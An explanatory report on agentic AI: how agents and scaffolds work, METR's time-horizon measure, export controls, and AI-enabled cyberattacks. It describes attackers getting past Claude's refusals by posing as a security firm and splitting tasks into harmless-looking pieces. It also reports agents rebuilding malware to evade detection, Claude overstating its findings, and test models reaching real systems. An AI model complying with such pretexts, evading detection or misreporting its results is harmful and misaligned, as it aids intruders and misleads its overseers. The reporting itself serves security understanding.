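# Agentic AI as a strategic technology: what it is, what states compete for and how they restrict it

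## What makes an AI system agentic, and how technology exports are controlled

Agentic AI systems, or AI agents, pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, choosing their own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most agents on sale in 2026 run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Companies use agents to write software, do research and operate computers. Governments are interested because agents can use the same abilities to break into networks, speed up AI research and support military staffs. China and the United States have moved to restrict who may buy, use or build such systems, largely with legal tools they first made for machine parts and blueprints.

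### One answer, or a loop

A calendar program might show some transatlantic meetings an hour late for two or three weeks each March because a line of its code treats London as always five hours ahead of New York. American clocks go forward before British ones, so the gap during those weeks is only four hours.

A programmer who brings this to a model that answers once will paste in some code, describe the symptom and get back a corrected version. The correction may well be right, but the model works only from what the programmer pasted, without running the code. If its fix is a special rule for March, the meetings will be wrong again in the last week of October, when British clocks go back a week before American ones. The programmer then has to spot the new fault and ask again.

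An agent receives the same complaint as a goal, along with access to the program's files and a way to run commands. The model first writes a plan to reproduce the fault, find its cause, change the code and run the tests. It then writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a command and its inputs, such as a search for every file that handles time zones. The model cannot run the search itself, so ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, runs the search and adds the result, called the observation, to the text the model will process next. Suppose the model now writes the March rule and calls for the tests, and the observation is a failure on a date in October. The model replaces the special rule with a lookup in a database of time zones, and the tests pass. The loop stops when the model writes a closing report instead of another tool call, or when it reaches a limit on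 time or text that the scaffold imposes.

The model reads, plans and chooses each next step. These abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. The scaffold supplies the tools, permissions, loop and memory. It sends the goal and the record of earlier steps back to the model at every turn, because the model retains nothing between calls. Either half can improve without the other. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributed a 1.9-fold gain in speed on web tasks to the combination of the new model and an updated version of Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Devin, another firm's coding agent, began using the same model in its own scaffold on launch day. Some products are nearly all scaffold. Manus, for instance, ran on models that other companies had trained.

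How much the scaffold matters depends on whether it is compared with another competent scaffold or with none. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran five models on the same tasks in two competent setups. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in one setup than in the other, but all the resulting scores stayed within the earlier margins of error. Without a scaffold, the model in the calendar example could not have run any tests.

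### Where the definitions part ways

There is no agreed definition of an agent, and the proposed definitions differ considerably in what they include. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven from computer science. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, including a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues excludes thermostats because it requires systems to take actions that keep advancing a goal over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

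Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems on four dimensions instead of classifying them as agentic or not. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. It runs from A.0, where the system can do only what its principal (the person or body it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change in its environment with how consequential that environment is, so an agent with narrow powers over physical objects gets the same score, E.3, as one with total control of a simulation. Goal complexity covers how many steps and choices lie between start and finish, whether the goal breaks into sub-goals, and whether it shifts along the way. Generality is how many fields the system can work in, so AlphaGo, which plays one board game, scores low.

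Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale distinguishes simulated environments, environments that an agent can affect only through human intermediaries, and physical environments with tangible objects. This leaves a gap for security. An agent that deletes a company's files over the internet seems to fit none of the three cleanly, because it does real damage without acting through a person or moving a tangible object.

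Other proposals keep to autonomy alone and measure it from the user's side. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the role left to the human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scheme for rating companies' in-house agents, sets them out in plain terms:

- L1, operator: the user directs every action.
- L2, collaborator: user and agent plan and act together.
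- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only for a go-ahead in risky situations.
- L5, observer: the user can watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off.

The two approaches can rank the same system differently, since a very capable model with restrictive permissions is an L1 agent. The scales also use the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the human is the consultant, at level 3. The compendium also reports the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues already place Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out research projects, at their highest level. Both claims can be true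 because A.5 requires a system to do everything unsupervised, while L5 requires only that the user do no more than watch and be able to switch the system off.

Writers also disagree about what an autonomous system is independent of. For Feng and colleagues, it is the user. For Russell and Norvig, it is the designer. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, they held that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. A rigid script that runs unattended for a month has almost no autonomy by that test, but plenty if judged by how little human supervision it needs.

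Researchers compiling lists of agents needed more practical criteria. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) catalogued deployed systems, leaving out bare models and most development kits. It drew its criteria from four characteristics that Chan and colleagues had proposed: underspecification (the user does not spell out how to reach the goal), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), includes a system only if it meets every criterion for agency and practicality and at least one for impact, which the developer's standing can satisfy. This is sensible for a catalogue, but it means that the index could include one agent and exclude an identical one because of who made them.

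Official definitions tend to be broader still. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers both chatbots and agents, and the Act as adopted does not define agents separately.

That is accurate, but it creates a problem for lawyers, because a licensing rule must define which items it covers. Graded scales have served regulators well for cars, where six levels of driving automation, from none to full, are in wide use, but an agent's job, unlike a car's, changes with every instruction. An agent's level can also change after the sale. At L4 the user may set the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, so changing a setting can move a product along the scale. A buyer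 can also raise a plain model's level by putting a scaffold around it. Phrases like "the majority of tasks" and "critical determinations", both from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of A.3, would invite disputes over nearly every product. For hard cases, the first index's decision chart ended with a step that let its compilers admit a system at their own discretion. Exporters facing criminal penalties would want a firmer test, and rule-makers often resort to measurable quantities, such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

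### Reliability over many steps

More autonomous agents take more steps without supervision, and small error rates compound over those steps. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the agent finishes with probability *pⁿ*. An agent with 99% success at each step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one with 99.9% success completes it about 90% of the time. The first agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and the second a task of about 690. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task ten times longer, which helps explain how a modest improvement in a model can suddenly make an agent worth paying for.

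In real agents, the steps are not independent, which can lower or raise the chance of success. An early mistake can lead to later ones. For example, an agent that misdiagnoses the calendar fault may go on to make a string of competent edits to the wrong file. Error correction can raise the chance of success. Suppose checks like the October test in the example catch nine in ten of the agent's errors, and the agent can retry each of those steps once with the same 99% chance of success. Its effective success rate per step rises to about 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to roughly 90%, even though it is no better at each first attempt. This works only where something exposes the error in time and the step can be retried, as when a software test fails. When an agent emails the wrong person, nothing exposes the mistake in time and the email can't be taken back.

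The simple formula poorly describes how GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, actually fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of methods and results, breaks down the model's performance on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors struck at random at each step, the model would have had similar, middling odds on all of these tasks because they are similar in length. Instead, some tasks seem to contain an obstacle that the model cannot get past however often it tries.

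### METR's time horizon

METR condenses this kind of record into one number, the time horizon. This is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which has become perhaps the most widely cited measure of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this remark, then criticises the measure.

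The derivation starts with people. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no usable human time, an expert estimates one. Then an agent, meaning a model plus a scaffold that METR has chosen to suit it, makes six independent attempts at each task, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

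p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where the fit chooses *h* and *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* governs how fast success falls away as tasks lengthen, and it fixes the horizon at stricter standards: the 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one. If the risk of failure per minute of work were constant, it would be a little less than a third. This too suggests that tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty for a machine, although part of the gap may come from the shape of the curve.

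A horizon of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, though people often misread it as how long the agent runs. On tasks it completes, an agent is typically several times faster than a person. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent can do a day of an employee's work, because METR's comparison is with a new hire or freelance contractor who comes to the task without background knowledge. Combining short tasks does not make a long one, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

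The table gives some of METR's estimates up to early 2026. The first five come from the January release of its second task suite, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figure follows a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

| Model and release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
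| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In the original paper, the horizon doubled about every seven months. On the second suite, the horizon for models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days, or a little over four months. By May 2026 the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

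On November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a harder set of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend has not slowed, but the comparison with humans is less reliable because most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

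The older one already had this weakness. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a March 2026 note on its modelling, METR (2026) calculated that four in five of its experts' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that the estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a consistent error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons themselves up or down by a factor of 2.3. The chart is therefore better evidence of how fast agents improve than of how good they are on a given date.

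Because there are so few long tasks, the results also depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. When METR dropped its public tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while those of most other models barely changed. Claude had done especially well on five public tasks in AI research. Its developer, Anthropic, told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR guesses that the drop reflects the noise in a small sample. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original suite more sharply. Only six of its samples lay between two and four hours, and most of those were security contests, so a company could have raised its score by training on such contests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally either, for much the same reasons.

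Another objection is that equal gains on the chart may not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units, as the Celsius scale does, so exponential improvement on a measure may not mean exponential improvement in ability.

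The most important criticism for policy is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy, since they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that agents do worse as tasks get messier, and METR tested the limits of what they can do in its November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes some improvement, though. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports similar shortcomings in six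 models given actual work from the research group Epoch AI, none of which met the standard expected of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of agents. Naam finds that at 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The internal horizons are minutes rather than hours. The exact ratios are uncertain, because the METR side of the comparison is converted from scores on another benchmark, and because some of the jobs that employees hand over may be impossible for anyone. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. An agent with a horizon of a week on checkable software tasks may still need a person every few minutes in an ordinary office. METR's figures are likely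 to be a better guide where success is easy to verify, as when a program either runs or crashes.

### Licences, bans and deemed exports

An export control is a rule that forbids a transfer abroad or requires a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls technology exports.

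Under a licence requirement, the exporter must apply before the transfer and state what is being sent, to whom and for what purpose. The agency can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. Whether an exporter needs a licence may depend on the item, the destination, the recipient or the intended use, so a company may need permission to sell a product in one country but not in another. Under a ban, the exporter cannot apply for permission. China's catalogue of controlled technologies lists prohibited technologies separately from restricted ones, which need a licence. In practice, a licence requirement can come close to a ban, because US agencies review some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means that the applicant should expect a refusal.

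US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export, and it can happen through a conversation or a look at a screen. Permanent residents are exempt. For an AI company with engineers from many countries, export controls can therefore limit who may work on which project. Technology that its owner has already published generally falls outside the US controls.

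### Five things a state can hold back

The parts of an AI agent can be transferred separately, so a state that wants to keep agents from a rival has to decide which part to restrict. The largest is the company and its staff. A buyer who acquires the company gets its scaffold, its customers and the people who know why the product works. Governments usually intervene in acquisitions by reviewing foreign investment or blocking a merger, and sometimes by keeping key people from leaving the country. Export rules can also apply if the deal would transfer controlled technology abroad.

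Know-how is the practical knowledge those people hold in memory and in notes, such as how to prepare training data, which training methods failed and how to build a scaffold that recovers from errors. It spreads through hiring, collaboration and published papers. A deemed-export rule targets this kind of transfer, but no authority can take back knowledge once someone has learned it.

Model weights are easier to define because they are a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, put any scaffold around it and retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards. The file is easy to copy and cannot be recalled once shared. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights, only later versions can be withheld.

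With service access, the developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface. This is the only transfer a state can reverse, since the company can close one account or a whole country's accounts within hours. This control is imperfect because customers can use intermediaries to hide their identity, and a rival can train another model on the model's outputs. This practice, known as distillation, copies some of the model's abilities without access to its weights.

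Finally, agentic AI needs computing power. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model. They also need chips to run it, because each turn of an agent's loop is another call to the model, and the number of calls grows with the number of agents. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can count, so they are the closest match to the goods export controls were first written for. But a customer abroad can also rent time on chips in a distant data centre, in which case only data crosses the border.

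## Agents in cyberattacks and cyberdefence

Breaking into a large organisation's network can take a skilled person days, because it may require dozens of small steps across many machines. An intruder can tell immediately whether most steps have worked, such as whether a password was accepted. An agent can therefore notice an error and try something else, as the coding agent did when its October test failed.

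An operator running one agent against one network can also start a hundred more, paying only for the computing time, and loses little when an attempt fails. If an agent gets into only one network in twenty, 100 independent attempts on similar networks will succeed about five times on average, and the chance that they all fail is about 0.6%. A criminal who will rob any company gains a great deal from this, more than a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry.

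Defenders can also use agents to search a program for flaws and to prove that a flaw is real by making the program fail.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that ran largely through Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful of them.

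A human operator entered a target into software that the group had built, which divided the operation into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, collected login details and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got round this by posing as a security firm doing a legitimate test, and each task looked harmless by itself.

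By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and, according to a shorter post by Anthropic, made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion. They decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. At that rate, one person could run more than twenty intrusions at once if nothing else needed attention. The actual saving was probably smaller. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated the work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

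Claude also made mistakes. It frequently overstated its findings, reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They could test a password by trying it, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is worthless requires knowledge of the subject.

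Security researchers soon questioned the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise (technical traces that other defenders could use to recognise the same intruder) and that existing products already detected the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

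Easterly's point applies especially to the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests, and it seems to leave out the work people did to build the attackers' software, which Klein called the hardest part. Anthropic also corrected its shorter post, which originally gave the peak as thousands of requests per second. There were thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

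Other critics doubted the whole story. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time while frustrating everyone else. But Anthropic's figure is the share of the work Claude did, not how often it complied, and the attackers' false identity partly explains why it cooperated. The Stack quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies seeking rules that favour them. Anthropic does have an interest in how governments regulate AI, which is a reason to want outside evidence.

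The attribution to China rests partly on evidence Anthropic has not published. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups and a list of targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the hackers kept office hours and took a break for a Chinese holiday. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the hackers wanted people to notice them.

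Other state-linked hackers later chose Claude too, which makes that explanation less necessary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an actor whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The actor's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt any that had been caught until it went undetected. In another, criminals used agents for nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 access tokens, which work like temporary passes, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The smallest operators included a lone activist using stolen access to AI models. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes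 another small operation, by two Chinese undergraduates whose agents produced more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

People still set the targets and reviewed what to steal. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such operations are. They suggest, however, that the 2025 campaign was an early example of a method that many kinds of attacker now use.

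### Mythos Preview and its limited release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic had used it to find, in a few weeks, thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser.

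Anthropic worried more about what Mythos Preview could do with a flaw once it had found one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into exploits, the code that takes advantage of them, and combine these into complete attacks. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release the model generally. It gave access to roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had models of similar ability. On June 2, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Ten days later, a US order forced the company to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models.

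Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, some pointed out that no catastrophe had followed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to the more dramatic predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because safeguards or attackers' slowness to adopt new tools could also explain why no catastrophe occurred.

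### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides evidence that does not depend on developers' own accounts. Its two main kinds of test are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. Ranges are harder because each successful step has to lead to the next. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

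| Range | What it simulates | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network: 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a person | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs in April; a newer version: 6 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview: unsolved in April; a newer version: 3 of 10 in May |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol: no runs; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: all 12 runs (published December) |

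*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the May scores, which come from a retest. On the simplifying assumption that every step has the same independent risk of failure, finishing 3 runs in 10 over 32 steps implies a success rate of about 96% per step, and finishing 6 in 10 implies about 98%, so a small gain in reliability per step was enough to double the number of complete attacks. Spending more on each run also helped, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per run.

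The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the latest results. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps to resemble the network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, helped review the security design. The models started without login details, and AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrator control of the research systems.

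AISI spent five months building its hardened cyber range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

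Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The range had automated protection but no staff to respond to alerts. It also lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The lack of staff seems to matter most for real attacks, since a security team has a fair chance of noticing an intruder that needs 15 hours. However, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results.

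*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reached a more cautious result. It found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor. The finding about targets depends heavily on what counts as "hardened", a word OpenAI also uses in its definition of "Critical" cyber ability. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

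Security evaluations can also go wrong. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during such tests over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

For much of 2026, attacks did not rise along with the test scores. Martin reported in late September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that attacks had not risen comparably.

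On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic frameworks, which are scaffolds that security professionals originally made to test their own side's defences. The most prominent is Artex, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

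The NCSC found that these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future frameworks may be stealthier.

Japan has seen a sharper increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is nearly eight times the daily rate. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the count includes all unauthorised access, with or without AI. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide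 since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

None of this evidence isolates the effect of AI, because attacks rise and fall for other reasons and investigators may now be looking harder for signs of agents. The British evidence is the most informative of the three because the NCSC identified the software that attackers used.

Three weeks earlier, on November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using agents on weaknesses that organisations had left open for years, such as a forgotten access key, and had little need for the new flaws.

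### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has so far helped defenders more with finding flaws than with fixing them. By late May 2026 the Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and 4,866 more that had been sent to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4% had a fix.

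A patch protects a system only once it is installed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a patch also helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. An organisation that updates slowly can therefore be in more danger after a patch is released than before. The NCSC now asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

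Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and says that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has still roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The damage may have grown by more or less than that, because attackers can use a common flaw against thousands of victims but a rare one against only a few.

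Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders also have more to lose from an agent's mistakes, since wrongly shutting down a hospital's computers may do as much harm as an intruder, whereas an attacker whose agent makes a wrong move usually loses only one attempt.

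Defenders also have advantages over the longer term. A software company has its own source code and can have agents search it for flaws before release. Anthropic hopes that this will give defenders a lasting advantage. Searching code before release would do little for old equipment that nobody can patch, which the NCSC advises organisations to take offline.

### Cheap models and the limits of controls

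The NCSC attributed the low cost of the autumn attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is a problem for any government that hopes to prevent cyberattacks by restricting the best closed models, because the attackers the NCSC describes did not need them. The NCSC had already forecast in 2025 that most attackers would repurpose commercial and open-source models.

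The developer of an open-weight model cannot watch for misuse or close an attacker's account. According to AISI reporting cited by KBY Technologies, these models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. At that lag, open models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and October 2026, about when the NCSC began to see more attacks. The timing suggests a link, but weaker models may have been enough for attacks on old weaknesses. The NCSC expects open models to reach abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test during 2027.

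Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders months to fix vulnerabilities. The benefit depends on what they fix in that time, and VulnCheck's count of fixes suggests that they have not fixed enough.

Developers can still cut off resold access when they detect misuse, but the reseller hides the real customer. Stolen access also hides who is using the model. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals used a victim's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer, for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A rule against serving a particular country will do little against resold or stolen access unless the developer can also verify its customers.

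Safeguards in the model are another barrier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the period its September report covers, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity only on models less capable than its Fable and Mythos models. Strong safeguards and restricted access may explain this, or the cheaper models may have been good enough for the attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that sophisticated attackers may avoid monitored services, in which case Anthropic's data would understate what they do.

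Controls on the best closed models matter most for attacks on well-defended networks. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but two models released within months of it succeeded every time. A state trying to enter a rival's protected systems would want the stronger models, and losing access to them could delay it unless it has a comparable model of its own. Controls can also target the attack software, as in China's proposal to list AI-driven malicious code, but the frameworks behind the autumn attacks already circulate widely.

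Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders. Project Glasswing tried to avoid this by choosing who received Mythos Preview, but it included only about 200 organisations even after its June expansion. Everyone else depended on those partners to find the flaws and on software makers to fix them.

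## Agents in software work and AI research

The skills that let an agent attack a network also let it write ordinary software. Agents may therefore make a state's economy more productive, starting with software companies, and speed up the research that produces better AI. The economic gains depend on millions of people changing how they work, in hospitals and factories as well as software firms. Faster AI research doesn't require such wide adoption, because a few companies do most of the leading work and their staff can use a new model before anyone else.

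### More code, and how much of it people use

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

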